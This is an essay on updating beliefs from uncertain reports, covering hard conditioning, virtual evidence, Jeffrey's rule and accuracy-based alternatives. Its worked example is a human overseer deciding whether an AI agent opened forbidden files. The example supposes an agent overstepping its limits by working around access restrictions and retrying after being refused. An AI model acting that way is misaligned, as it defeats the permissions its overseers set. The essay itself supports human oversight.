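# Updating on uncertain reports: hard conditioning, Jeffrey conditioning and Dempster-Shafer theory in AI oversight

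## Reports, events and what they are evidence for

Belief updating is the revision of degrees of belief in the light of new information. The standard rule, Bayesian conditioning, starts from a proposition that someone has learned for certain and calculates the probability of everything else given that proposition. Much of what people learn is less certain because it comes from witnesses, sensors or laboratory tests that may be wrong. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have devised several rules for such cases. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, starts from a new degree of belief in the reported event. Virtual evidence, a method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts from the strength of the report as evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory lets part of the support for a claim stay uncommitted. These rules can lead to different conclusions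 from the same report.

An overseer is a person who reviews incident reports about an AI system and can check, restrict or stop it. Overseers often know of an incident only through a written report from a monitoring program, a colleague or a user. They have to decide what to believe about the incident, and then what to believe about the system.

### The report, the event and the wider claim

Suppose an overseer receives a report that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) opened files it was not allowed to open. Let R be the arrival of the report, E the event that the agent opened those files, and H the claim the overseer most needs to judge, that this model tends to exceed its permissions. R is about as certain as anything in the case, because the overseer has the report on the screen.

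R can be true while E is false, because reports can be wrong. E can be true while H is false, for example, if a badly configured folder once leads a well-behaved agent into forbidden files. H can also be true while E is false, because a model with a bad tendency does not act on it every time.

Courts have to keep these things apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* shows that lawyers use "evidence" for all of them: the testimony a witness gives, the fact it is meant to establish, and a fact used as a premise for a further conclusion. Suppose an expert testifies that the accused's fingerprints were in a room where a theft took place, and cross-examination then shows that the expert lied about the match. The testimony stays in the court's record, but if nothing else placed the accused in the room, lawyers would say there is now no evidence that he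 was there. R is still on record, but E has lost its support and can no longer be used to infer H.

*Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* calls this kind of reasoning "cascaded" and credits the legal scholar Wigmore with first pointing out how common it is. For example, a witness who is not fully credible places the defendant at the scene of a crime. The court must first use the witness's credibility to judge how likely the defendant is to have been there. Then, assuming the defendant was there, it must judge how strongly that presence bears on guilt. Doubt about the witness belongs to the first judgement, and doubt about what the presence means belongs to the second. Someone who combines the two judgements can easily count one doubt twice or leave the other out.

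### Credence, conditional probability and odds

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. A person can give E a credence of 0.1 even though the agent either opened the files or did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) makes the same point about trials: a person with incomplete evidence can hold a degree of belief between 0 and 1 even if the objective chance of a past event is now 1 or 0.

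The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H given E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that E is true. It can differ greatly from P(E given H). *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a random American who was alive on 1 January 2000. The probability that this person died within the year, given that they were 75 or older, was about 0.08, while the probability that they were 75 or older, given that they died within the year, was 0.57.

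Bayes' theorem connects the two directions, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the credence in a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

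These figures for the overseer's case are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The overseer gives H a prior of 0.2. The probability that the agent opened forbidden files on this occasion is 0.4 if the model tends to exceed its permissions and 0.025 if it doesn't. So P(E) is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. The likelihood ratio of E for H is 0.4 / 0.025 = 16, which raises the odds on H from 1:4 to 4:1, so P(H given E) is 0.8. If the event did not happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.975, or about 0.615, and P(H given not-E) is 0.133.

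The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal probabilism describes a child-abuse case in which the prosecution points out that only 3 percent of non-abused children show a certain rocking movement. If 3 percent of abused children also show it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. An overseer who hears that well-behaved models hardly ever open forbidden files also needs to know how often badly behaved models open them.

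A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, which is different from the claim's posterior probability. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.001 to 0.35 is very strong, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

### How good the source is, and how likely the event

So far the event has been either true or false, with no source between it and the overseer. We now add a source, which is sound if its report depends on whether the event happened. Let S be the proposition that the source is sound. In this example, a sound source reports the event exactly when E is true, and an unsound source reports it half the time, regardless of E. The overseer's credence in S is 0.8, whether or not E and H are true.

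If the event happened, a sound source (probability 0.8) always reports it and an unsound source (probability 0.2) reports it half the time, so P(R given E) is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the event did not happen, only an unsound source reports that it did, again half the time, so P(R given not-E) is 0.1. The source has no separate information about the model's character, so R bears on H only through E.

| Quantity | Value |
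|---|---|
| P(H): the model tends to exceed its permissions | 0.2 |
| P(E given H) | 0.4 |
| P(E given not-H) | 0.025 |
| P(E): the agent opened files it was not allowed to open | 0.1 |
| P(H given E) | 0.8 |
| P(H given not-E) | 0.133 |
| P(S): the source is sound | 0.8 |
| P(R given E) | 0.9 |
| P(R given not-E) | 0.1 |

Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, describe such a source in both ways. One can state only its rates of true and false alarms, here 0.9 and 0.1, as doctors do for a medical test, or one can add a reliability variable S and assume that an unreliable source answers at random. The two descriptions agree on a single report, but a model with S also lets the overseer work out what a report reveals about the source. Haenni and Hartmann insist that any such model represents what someone knows about a source, which may be far from how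 the source really behaves. The coin-flipping in this example should be understood in the same way. Few real monitors or colleagues report at random, but an overseer who has no idea how a bad source goes wrong may have no better assumption to use.

With these figures, we can call the source 90 percent accurate, since it is right nine times in ten whether or not the event happened. But a report makes the event 50 percent likely, not 90 percent, because the event's prior probability is only 10 percent. In 1,000 occasions like this one, the agent opens forbidden files on 100, and the source reports 90 of those. On the other 900 nothing happens, and the source reports an incident on 90 of those as well. The overseer receives 180 reports, and half of them are true. In odds, the prior on E is 1 to 9, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the posterior odds are even, so P(E given R) is 0.5.

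Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert testifies that a defendant's blood matches blood from the scene, and that someone who did not leave it would match by coincidence 5 percent of the time. A careless listener concludes that there is a 95 percent probability that the defendant left the blood. If that probability was 1 percent before the match, it should be about 17 percent afterward.

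If a source errs equally often in both directions, the probability of the event after its report equals the source's accuracy only when the event was as likely as not to begin with. The result depends heavily on the prior, which is often the number an overseer can defend least. If the overseer had given E a prior of 0.01, the same report would have raised it to about 0.08; from a prior of 0.3, it would have raised it to about 0.79. The encyclopedia's entry describes a sensible response, which is to try a range of plausible priors and see whether the conclusion holds. The report is still useful, because it raised the probability of E from 0.1 to 0.5, and few overseers would ignore an even chance of a breach.

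If the overseer accepts every figure in the table, Bayes' theorem puts credence in E at 0.5 after reading R. Credence in H must lie between 0.133, its value if the event certainly did not happen, and 0.8, its value if it certainly did. Someone who treats "a report says it happened" as "it happened" will put H at 0.8. In practice, overseers often lack such a table. They may have no error rates for the source, or they may receive a number from someone else and have to work out what kind of number it is.

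### Kinds of uncertain evidence, and their confusing names

Most of the literature on that last difficulty is about Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them. *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks* (Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, 2015) reviewed how authors and software used the terms and proposed a clearer set.

Hard evidence fixes a variable at one value. If the overseer opens the access log, trusts it completely and finds the forbidden files there, E goes to 1.

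Likelihood evidence, which Pearl called virtual evidence, suits an observation that may be inaccurate. Ben Mrad and colleagues give the example of a program that reads handwriting. For a blurred letter, it returns 0.8 for "v", 0.4 for "u" and 0.1 for "n". These numbers don't have to add up to 1, because each is the probability of seeing that blur if the writer meant that letter. They don't take into account how common each letter is in the language, so whoever uses them has to supply that. The report R is also likelihood evidence, with 0.9 for E and 0.1 for not-E.

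Probabilistic evidence is a new set of credences about a variable, which replaces whatever the recipient believed about it before. Ben Mrad and colleagues further divide it by whether later information may change those credences. Suppose a survey finds that half the workers in a factory suffer from breathlessness. No further fact about the factory will change that proportion for the workforce as a whole. But one half is only the initial credence that a particular worker is affected, and learning that the worker recently travelled abroad may change it.

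| Kind | What arrives | Effect on the earlier credence in E | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard evidence | E, as a certainty | Sets it to 1 | Observation, regular finding |
| Likelihood evidence | The probability of the report if E is true and if E is false | Combines with it | Virtual evidence; in some software, soft evidence |
| Probabilistic evidence, not fixed | A new credence in E, open to later revision | Replaces it | The input to Jeffrey's rule |
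| Probabilistic evidence, fixed | A probability that later information may not change | Replaces it | Soft evidence |

"Soft evidence" appears twice in that table, with different meanings. Marco Valtorta and other researchers use it for probabilities that must stay fixed, but four of the nine software packages that Ben Mrad and colleagues checked in April 2014 used it for likelihood evidence. "Uncertain evidence" is no clearer, since many authors use it for everything that is not hard evidence. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) uses both terms only informally, not as technical terms. "Soft updating" can still describe any update that leaves the reported event less than certain, as long as it is not taken to specify which kind of number was received.

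Confusing likelihoods with new credences can change the answer. *Uncertain Evidence in Bayesian Networks*, by Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, gives an example using a small model of snowfall and traffic. An observation rules out the two lowest ranges of snowfall and assigns 0.5 to each of the two highest. Treating these values as likelihoods combines them with the prior, which strongly favors the lower of the two remaining ranges, and gives a 0.881 probability of congestion. Treating them as new credences overrides the prior and gives 0.783. In a medical example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, the probability of the same disease is 12 percent on one reading and 3 percent on the other.

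*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) explains that the two readings correspond to opposite directions of reasoning. Jeffrey's rule needs the probability of the event given the evidence, while virtual evidence needs the probability of the evidence given the event. Confusing them resembles the prosecutor's fallacy in the fingerprint example, but here both probabilities are legitimate, and the error is using one in the rule that requires the other.

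An overseer should take care with a message that reads "unauthorised file access, 0.9", because the right update depends on what the 0.9 means. If it is how often the source raises the alarm when the event has happened, and the false alarm rate is 0.1, credence in E should go to 0.5. If it is a colleague's conclusion after weighing the logs, the source's record and the rarity of such events, an overseer who trusts that judgement should move credence in E to 0.9. By Ben Mrad and colleagues' test, a number can replace a prior only if it holds "all things considered". That includes things the recipient knows and the sender may not. If the overseer has already seen a second log that the colleague never opened, the colleague's 0.9 doesn't take that log into account, and adopting it would mean discarding that evidence.

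## Hard conditioning: treating a report as confirmed

One way to deal with the gap between a report and an event is to close it: check the event until nobody seriously doubts it, then update as if it were certain. Bayesian conditioning is the rule for that case. When someone becomes certain of E, their new credence in any claim H should equal their old credence in H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H given E) = old P(H and E) / old P(E)

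In the overseer's case, credence in H rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

Before the update, the overseer assigns a probability of 0.08 to a badly behaved model that opened the files, 0.12 to a badly behaved model that didn't, 0.02 to a well-behaved model that did and 0.78 to a well-behaved model that didn't. Conditioning on E removes the 0.12 and the 0.78, then multiplies the other two probabilities by ten so that they sum to 1, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1.

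### When certainty is a reasonable shortcut

Few checks remove all doubt. Suppose the overseer finds the forbidden files in the access log but still sees a 1 percent chance that the log is wrong. Credence in H should then be about 0.793 instead of 0.8. If the overseer will suspend the agent whenever credence in H is above 0.5, the difference can't affect the decision, and treating E as certain is simpler. The same 1 percent might matter a great deal to a company about to publicly accuse a supplier of a breach. Whether to treat E as certain therefore depends on every decision that will use it.

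The rule also assumes that the overseer has learned E and nothing else important. Michael Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* shows that statements of the rule can easily omit this assumption. Suppose someone thinks a vase is as likely to be blue as green, and that it may be neither. They glimpse it in dim light, become certain that it is blue or green, and become 99 percent confident that it is green. Conditioning on "blue or green" would put green at 0.5, which is plainly wrong. Rescorla therefore restricts the rule to cases where the new certainty causes all the other changes in credence. An overseer reading a log may notice signs, short of proof, that the agent kept trying after the system refused it access, and would be ignoring those signs if they set their credence in H to 0.8.

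### Certainty is permanent

Once P(E) is 1, P(E given F) is also 1 for every F with a probability above zero, so later conditioning can't lower the overseer's credence in E, even if E never happened. The overseer has no credence left in the possibilities where E is false, and conditioning can only rescale the credence that remains.

Suppose the overseer receives a second, independent log whose contents are 99 times more probable if the agent never opened the files. An overseer with a credence of 0.5 in E would drop to 0.01. An overseer with a credence of 0.999 would drop to about 0.91, and then to about 0.09 after another such log. An overseer with a credence of 1 would stay at 1 however many logs arrived, and would see no reason for further checks. Their credence in H would also stay at 0.8, because the logs affect the probability of H only through E.

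Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, works through a medical case. John has a 2.5 percent chance of having a rare disease and takes a test that is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not he has it. He reads the result as positive, conditions on that, and raises his credence in the disease to about 0.33. Then he rereads the letter and sees that the result was negative. His credence should fall to about 0.001, but the conditioning formula requires him to divide by the probability of a negative result, which he set to zero when he conditioned on a positive one.

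Richard Jeffrey avoided such certainties by letting experience raise E to a high credence short of 1. Rescorla wants to keep ordinary conditioning because so much of science uses it. He uses the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability, which allows conditioning on propositions with zero probability. The theory alone doesn't settle John's case, because it would allow his credence in the disease to become 0.001, 0.5 or 0.9999. So Rescorla also requires John to keep the conditional credences he had before he opened the letter, which gives 0.001. An overseer who had kept the original table could do the same, and lower H from 0.8 to 0.133 on finding that E was false.

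This repair works when someone becomes certain of the opposite result. It doesn't cover evidence that only makes the old certainty look doubtful, such as the news that the assistant who reported a measurement is a habitual liar. In a well-known example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, you put one red ball and one black ball in a bag, then draw a ball and replace it 10,000 times, and every draw is red. Williamson thinks you should stop being certain that you put a black ball in. Rescorla disagrees, and argues that if you really were certain, you should stay certain and suspect that the black ball has since fallen out through a hole. He adds that perhaps you should not have become certain in the first place.

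I think that last remark matters most for overseers, because most evidence against an incident is like the red draws. It is usually another log, a colleague's doubts or a failed attempt to reproduce the event, and rarely proof that nothing happened. Keeping the old figures is an easy precaution. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed storing the original probabilities with a list of the evidence accepted so far, so that a person can strike an item off the list and recalculate. Rescorla points out that this method lets people undo an update but gives no rule for when they should.

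### Must the evidence be true?

Philosophers have stated the conditioning rule in two ways, which differ only when someone becomes certain of something false. Rescorla calls a statement of the rule "factive" if it applies only to true evidence. Frank Ramsey's early version is about a "fact observed", and John Earman's is about something a person has "learned for sure", which also suggests that it is true. Bas van Fraassen's version is non-factive because it counts as evidence whatever a person now gives probability 1, whether or not it is true.

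Rescorla favours the non-factive reading because people become certain of false things in every field that uses the rule. Scientists misread instruments, and statisticians condition on a carbon-dating measurement that may be wrong. A factive rule gives no guidance in these cases. Suppose an overseer becomes certain that the agent opened the files, but it didn't. On the factive reading, the rule never applied to them, whereas on the non-factive reading they followed it correctly when they moved H to 0.8, and any fault lies in how they became certain. The non-factive reading is more useful to someone reviewing the mistake, because it directs them to the overseer's check rather than the arithmetic.

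Rescorla notes that two standard arguments for conditioning, as usually presented, require the evidence to be true, so they did not support the non-factive reading. One is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The other is that conditioning gives the best expected accuracy. Rescorla has since reported extending the betting argument to false evidence. But avoiding such bets does not guarantee that someone who starts from false evidence will reach the truth.

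One might try to avoid the problem by conditioning only on claims that are nearly impossible to get wrong, such as "it looks to me as if the needle points to 5". Rescorla replies that people can be wrong even about their own experiences, and that scientists treat the instrument reading as their evidence. His second point applies less to an overseer, who can condition on the fact that a report arrived, which is almost as certain as an experience and much easier to share.

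### Conditioning on the arrival of a report

The overseer can apply the same rule to R instead of E. A badly behaved model produces a report with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A well-behaved model produces one with probability 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.975 × 0.1 = 0.12. The likelihood ratio for H is therefore 3.5 for R, compared with 16 for E. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3.5 to 4, so credence in H rises from 0.2 to 0.467. Credence in E becomes 0.5.

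| What the overseer conditions on | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| R: a report says the agent opened the files | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| E: the agent opened the files | 1 | 0.8 |

Both updates are hard conditioning and use the same prior credences. If the threshold for suspending the agent is 0.5, an overseer who conditions on R leaves it running, while one who conditions on E suspends it. Before any check, the overseer has learned only R.

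In this example the two answers differ because the report may be false. Even with a perfectly truthful source, the overseer would still need to take R into account rather than condition only on what the report says. The best-known demonstration is the Monty Hall problem, which is based on a game show.

### Monty Hall and coarsening at random

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability for each, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2.

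A contestant who conditions on the content of the host's message, "the car is not behind door 3", gets the wrong answer even though the message is true. The content leaves doors 1 and 2 with a probability of 1/2 each, so switching seems pointless. But the host always opens a door with a goat, and never the contestant's own. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and if we suppose he tosses a coin, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. Conditioning on the fact that he opened door 3 therefore gives door 2 a probability of 2/3, and the contestant should switch.

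Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines when this shortcut is safe. It compares a "naive" list of possibilities, which covers only the state of the world (where the car is), with a "sophisticated" list that also covers what the source would say in each state. Conditioning on the sophisticated list takes the host's habits into account. Conditioning on the naive list gives the same answer exactly when a condition called coarsening at random holds, meaning that the probability of receiving the message is the same in every possible state in which the message is true. The name comes from statistics, where a "coarsened" observation narrows down the true state without identifying it. The host's message does not meet this condition, because its probability is 1/2 in one state where it is true and 1 in the other.

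Changing the host's habits doesn't help. If he always opens door 3 when he has a choice, then his opening door 3 leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But when he opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, and conditioning on "not behind door 2" would still give door 3 a probability of only 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that if a source has two possible messages, and both are sometimes true together but not always, the condition can't hold for both. The condition is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only when no two of the possible messages can be true at once.

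This gives a second reason for checking an incident before treating it as certain. An accurate access log records either "opened" or "did not open", which can't both be true. An overseer who decides to check the log, and will get a result either way, can safely condition on the result. Grünwald and Halpern also show that the condition holds when the choice of which sensor to read doesn't depend on the state of the world, provided each sensor always gives its one correct reading. Choosing at random which logs to inspect would meet that requirement, but inspecting only the logs that a supplier suggests might not.

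### A reporter who files only some events

Incident reports often come from people or programs that pass on some events and leave out others. To isolate the effect of that selection, suppose the reporter never files a false report. Suppose also that an agent can get into forbidden files in two ways. A badly configured folder may let it in, with probability 0.02 whether or not the model tends to exceed its permissions. Or the agent may work around a restriction, with probability 0.38 if the model has that tendency and 0.005 if it doesn't. These probabilities add up to the 0.4 and 0.025 used so far.

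Every report has the same wording, "the agent opened files it was not allowed to open". What the overseer should believe depends on the reporter's policy.

| Which events the reporter files | H after a report | H after no report |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.8 | 0.133 |
| Half of them, chosen by lot | 0.8 | 0.168 |
| Only those due to a badly configured folder | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only workarounds | 0.95 | 0.135 |

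Conditioning on content gives 0.8 in every row. That is correct for a reporter who files everything or files half at random, because a workaround and a configuration fault are then equally likely to produce a report. It is badly wrong for the other two reporters. If a reporter passes on only configuration faults, the reported breaches are real but give no evidence about the model, so credence in H should stay at 0.2. The running example avoids this problem because R bears on H only through E.

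The absence of a report is also a message, but its content rules nothing out, so conditioning on that content would leave the probability of H at 0.2. In three of the four rows, however, silence should lower that probability. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients drop out of a drug trial. Grünwald and Halpern describe a trial in which physicians judged that the drug affected the dropouts very differently from the patients who stayed. Estimating the effect from the remaining patients alone would have meant treating the missing results as if they were missing at random.

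Overseers cannot, in general, detect selection by studying only the reports they have. Grünwald and Halpern cite a result by Gill, van der Laan and Robins showing that any mix of messages a source produces could also come from an arrangement that satisfies coarsening at random. An overseer has to learn about the reporter's policy in some other way, for example by asking what the reporter leaves out or by checking a random sample of unreported activity.

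Without that information, the overseer needs credences about the reporting policy. Someone who thinks "only configuration faults" and "only workarounds" equally likely should still raise their credence in H to 0.8, because by their lights the two kinds of event are equally likely to produce a report. But an even split is hard to justify when the reporter has an interest in the result. If the reports come from the team that built the agent, and the overseer thinks it three times as likely that the team files only the excusable configuration faults as that it files only the workarounds, the same true report should raise their credence in H to about 0.63.

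## Jeffrey conditioning: when the event is only probably true

Conditioning on a report works if the overseer can state exactly what they received and how probable it was in each possible case, but people often can't. An overseer may skim a long, badly formatted access log and become fairly confident that the agent opened forbidden files, yet be unable to point to the lines that convinced them. Their credence in E has risen, perhaps for good reason, but they haven't become certain of anything that would explain the rise.

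Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, argues that most everyday learning is like this. He borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare that you know is read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two about equally likely. On hearing the voice, you become 90 percent sure that it is Gielgud's. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but you could not describe it in a sentence you fully believe, and you would probably not recognise an accurate one if someone else wrote it. Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in this, since people recognise friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

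You did become certain of a few things, such as that you heard a man's voice. Jeffrey argued that conditioning on all of them together would leave out most of what you learned. He called his wider position radical probabilism. Huttegger's *Radical Probabilism* (2017) quotes his slogan for it, "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

### The rule and its derivation

Jeffrey's rule starts from the new credence in the event, here called q, and works out what follows for everything else:

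new P(H) = q × old P(H given E) + (1 − q) × old P(H given not-E)

The result is an average of the two conditional credences, weighted by how likely the overseer now thinks each case is. In the running example those credences are 0.8 and 0.133. If the overseer has a credence of 0.5 in E after reading the log, its credence in H becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.133 = 0.467.

| New credence in E (q) | New credence in H |
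|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 0.9 | 0.733 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

The last row is hard conditioning, which is Jeffrey's rule with q set to 1. The updates in the other rows can be reversed. If an overseer who gave E a probability of 0.9 later finds that the log was worthless and goes back to 0.1, the rule returns the probability of H to 0.2.

The rule also works for a partition with more than two members. The overseer sets a new credence for each member, multiplies it by the old credence in H given that member, and adds up the results.

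The derivation takes two steps. Any coherent set of credences, old or new, satisfies

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

The law of total probability also holds for the new credences, with q as the new P(E). If the experience changed the overseer's mind about whether E is true but not about what E or not-E would mean for H, both conditional credences keep their old values. Substituting those values gives Jeffrey's rule. The assumption that the conditional credences stay the same is called rigidity. Jeffrey points out that someone whose credences are coherent before and after a change has followed the rule if and only if the change was rigid.

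He illustrates it with the claim that the reader on the record, whoever he is, loved Vivien Leigh. Before hearing the voice, you thought this likely if the reader was Olivier and unlikely if he was Gielgud. Hearing the voice changed neither judgement. Your credence in the claim falls only because you now think the reader is probably Gielgud.

### When rigidity fails

In the running example, the report R is evidence about H only through E, so rigidity holds. Suppose instead that false reports are more common about badly behaved models, perhaps because a monitor mistakes other suspicious things they do for file access. When E is false, a report arrives with probability 0.3 if H is true and 0.1 if it isn't. When E is true, it still arrives with probability 0.9.

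Conditioning on R takes all of this into account. The four combinations of H and E began with credences of 0.08, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.78. Multiplying each by the probability of a report gives:

- 0.072 for a badly behaved model that opened the files
- 0.018 for a well-behaved model that opened them
- 0.036 for a badly behaved model that didn't
- 0.078 for a well-behaved model that didn't

These add up to 0.204. E has 0.09 of that total, so its new credence is 0.441. H has 0.108, so its new credence is 0.529.

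An overseer who puts the correct probability of 0.441 for E into Jeffrey's rule gets 0.427 for H, which is too low. The calculation uses the old value of 0.133 for P(H given not-E), but the report has raised that value to 0.036 / 0.114, or about 0.316, because even a false report is now some evidence of a badly behaved model. If the threshold for suspending the agent is 0.5, the mistake leaves the agent running.

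Schwan and Stern (2017), in *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize*, offer a test for such cases. The test is to draw a causal diagram that includes the learning experience, then check whether the partition blocks every route by which the experience could carry information about H. In the original example, the model's character affects whether it opens the files, and the opening affects whether a report arrives, so fixing E blocks the route. In the altered example, the model's character also affects the report directly, and fixing E leaves that second route open.

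Sometimes a finer partition restores rigidity. In the last section, an agent could get into forbidden files through a badly configured folder or a deliberate workaround. Credence in H is 0.2 given the first and 0.95 given the second, and workarounds initially accounted for four-fifths of the probability of E. Suppose the log leaves the overseer's credence in E at 0.5 but makes the two explanations equally likely. The two-way partition still gives a credence in H of 0.467. A three-way partition, with 0.25 for a workaround, 0.25 for a configuration fault and 0.5 for no breach, gives 0.354.

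Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that the same problem affects hard conditioning. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and you have bet that all three will land heads. You then become certain that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. If you learned this from a sign behind a curtain, your credence in winning should be 1/6, as conditioning requires. If instead you saw one of those two coins land heads but couldn't tell whose it was, your credence should be 1/4. The usual reply is that what you saw is additional evidence, and you should condition on that too. Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but doubts that people can describe how they learned something in such detail. This doubt applies more to overseers who rely on an impression from a log than to those who read a written report, who can usually say what evidence they received.

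An overseer can always make rigidity hold by dividing the partition until each member settles every question, including whether H is true. Jeffrey dismisses this as starting again from scratch, because the overseer would then have to judge H directly and the rule would add nothing.

Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, sorts the rules by what an experience changes. Hard conditioning applies when an experience makes one proposition certain and leaves the credences conditional on it unchanged. Jeffrey's rule applies when an experience changes the credences on a partition without making any member certain, again with the conditional credences unchanged. List, Bradley and Dietrich use the name Adams revision for the rule that applies when an experience changes a conditional credence itself. Suppose an audit convinces the overseer that well-behaved models open forbidden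 files 10 percent of the time, not 2.5 percent. The overseer's credence in H stays at 0.2, but P(H given E) falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and any later use of Jeffrey's rule should start from the new figure.

Bradley adds that rigidity can fail when a change in one belief gives someone a reason to change a conditional belief. An overseer who becomes fairly confident of a breach might reason that the company's folders are probably in worse order than the overseer had thought, in which case a breach is weaker evidence about the model. No formula can predict whether the overseer will have this thought. Bradley therefore regards the conditioning rules as tools in what Jeffrey called the "art of judgment" and denies that they are valid rules of inference.

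### Sure losses and least change

One defence of the rule uses bets. Suppose the overseer gives E a credence of 0.5 and keeps the conditional credences at 0.8 and 0.133, but settles on 0.6 for H instead of 0.467. They would then regard all of these bets as fair:

1. They pay £60 for a bet that returns £100 if H is true.
2. They accept £80 for a bet on which they must pay out £100 if H is true, with the £80 refunded if E is false.
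3. They accept £13.33 for a bet on which they must pay out £100 if H is true, with the £13.33 refunded if E is true.
4. They bet £33.33 at even odds that E is false.

Whether or not E is true, exactly one of the second and third bets stands, and its payout cancels any winnings from the first. That leaves the overseer with a gain of £20 if E is true and a loss of £46.67 if it is false. With the fourth bet, the overseer loses £13.33 in either case. An overseer who had given H a probability of 0.467 would have paid only £46.67 for the first bet and broken even.

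The published proofs extend this idea to bets made at different times, some before the experience and some after. According to *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019), Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that when rigidity holds, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who breaks Jeffrey's rule, even without knowing more than that person does. Brian Skyrms showed in 1987 that people who follow the rule are safe from such a series of bets. Following the rule keeps a person's credences consistent with one another, but it doesn't ensure that q is well chosen.

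Another defence is that the rule changes credences as little as possible. A common measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possibility, take the logarithm of the new credence divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new credences as weights:

divergence = sum of new P(w) × log(new P(w) / old P(w)), over every possibility w

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It is the sum of two parts, one from changing the probability of E to q and one from changing the credences conditional on E and on not-E. The first part is the same for everyone who adopts q. The second is zero exactly when the conditional credences don't change, so Jeffrey's rule, which keeps them fixed, gives the smallest possible total.

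Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a short proof of Bart Jacobs's related theorem that Jeffrey's rule never worsens the fit between a person's predictions and what they observe. Before reading the log, the overseer expected a breach with probability 0.1. After raising the probability of E to 0.5 and of H to 0.467, they should expect a breach on a similar future occasion with probability 0.467 × 0.4 + 0.533 × 0.025 = 0.2. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their prediction and the 0.5 has fallen from 0.51 to 0.22, using natural logarithms.

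Jeffrey did not think that least change justified his rule. If rigidity holds, coherence alone establishes the rule, and if it fails, a small change may be the wrong one. He took the results to show that the measures of closeness were sensible.

### The challenge from accuracy

The case for least change also depends on how one measures change. *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2010) starts from the principle that people should make their credences as close to the truth as they can. It scores a set of credences by its squared distance from the truth, where the true possibility counts as 1 and every other possibility as 0. Someone who has to change their credence in E to q should then choose the new credences with the lowest expected score, calculated from their old credences.

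This principle supports hard conditioning when someone learns E for certain. When the credence in E only moves to q, it supports a different rule from Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the credence in every possibility within E by the same number. The alternative adds or subtracts the same amount for each of them, and does the same within not-E. If a subtraction would take a credence below zero, the rule sets it to zero and spreads the rest of the subtraction over the other possibilities.

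Leitgeb and Pettigrew give an example with a figure seen in the distance. It is Paul with probability 1/3, Jeff with probability 1/2 or Taj, the only woman of the three, with probability 1/6. A better look moves the probability that the person is male from 5/6 to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives Paul 0.2 and Jeff 0.3, while the alternative gives them 0.167 and 0.333. The expected inaccuracy is 0.780 for Jeffrey's rule and 0.778 for the alternative. (The article prints 35/54 for the second figure, but its formula gives 7/9.)

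The difference is tiny there but large for the overseer. Treating the four combinations of H and E as the possibilities and moving E to 0.5 gives:

| Possibility | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly behaved model, files opened | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Well-behaved model, files opened | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Badly behaved model, files not opened | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0 |
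| Well-behaved model, files not opened | 0.78 | 0.433 | 0.5 |
| Total credence in H | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.28 |

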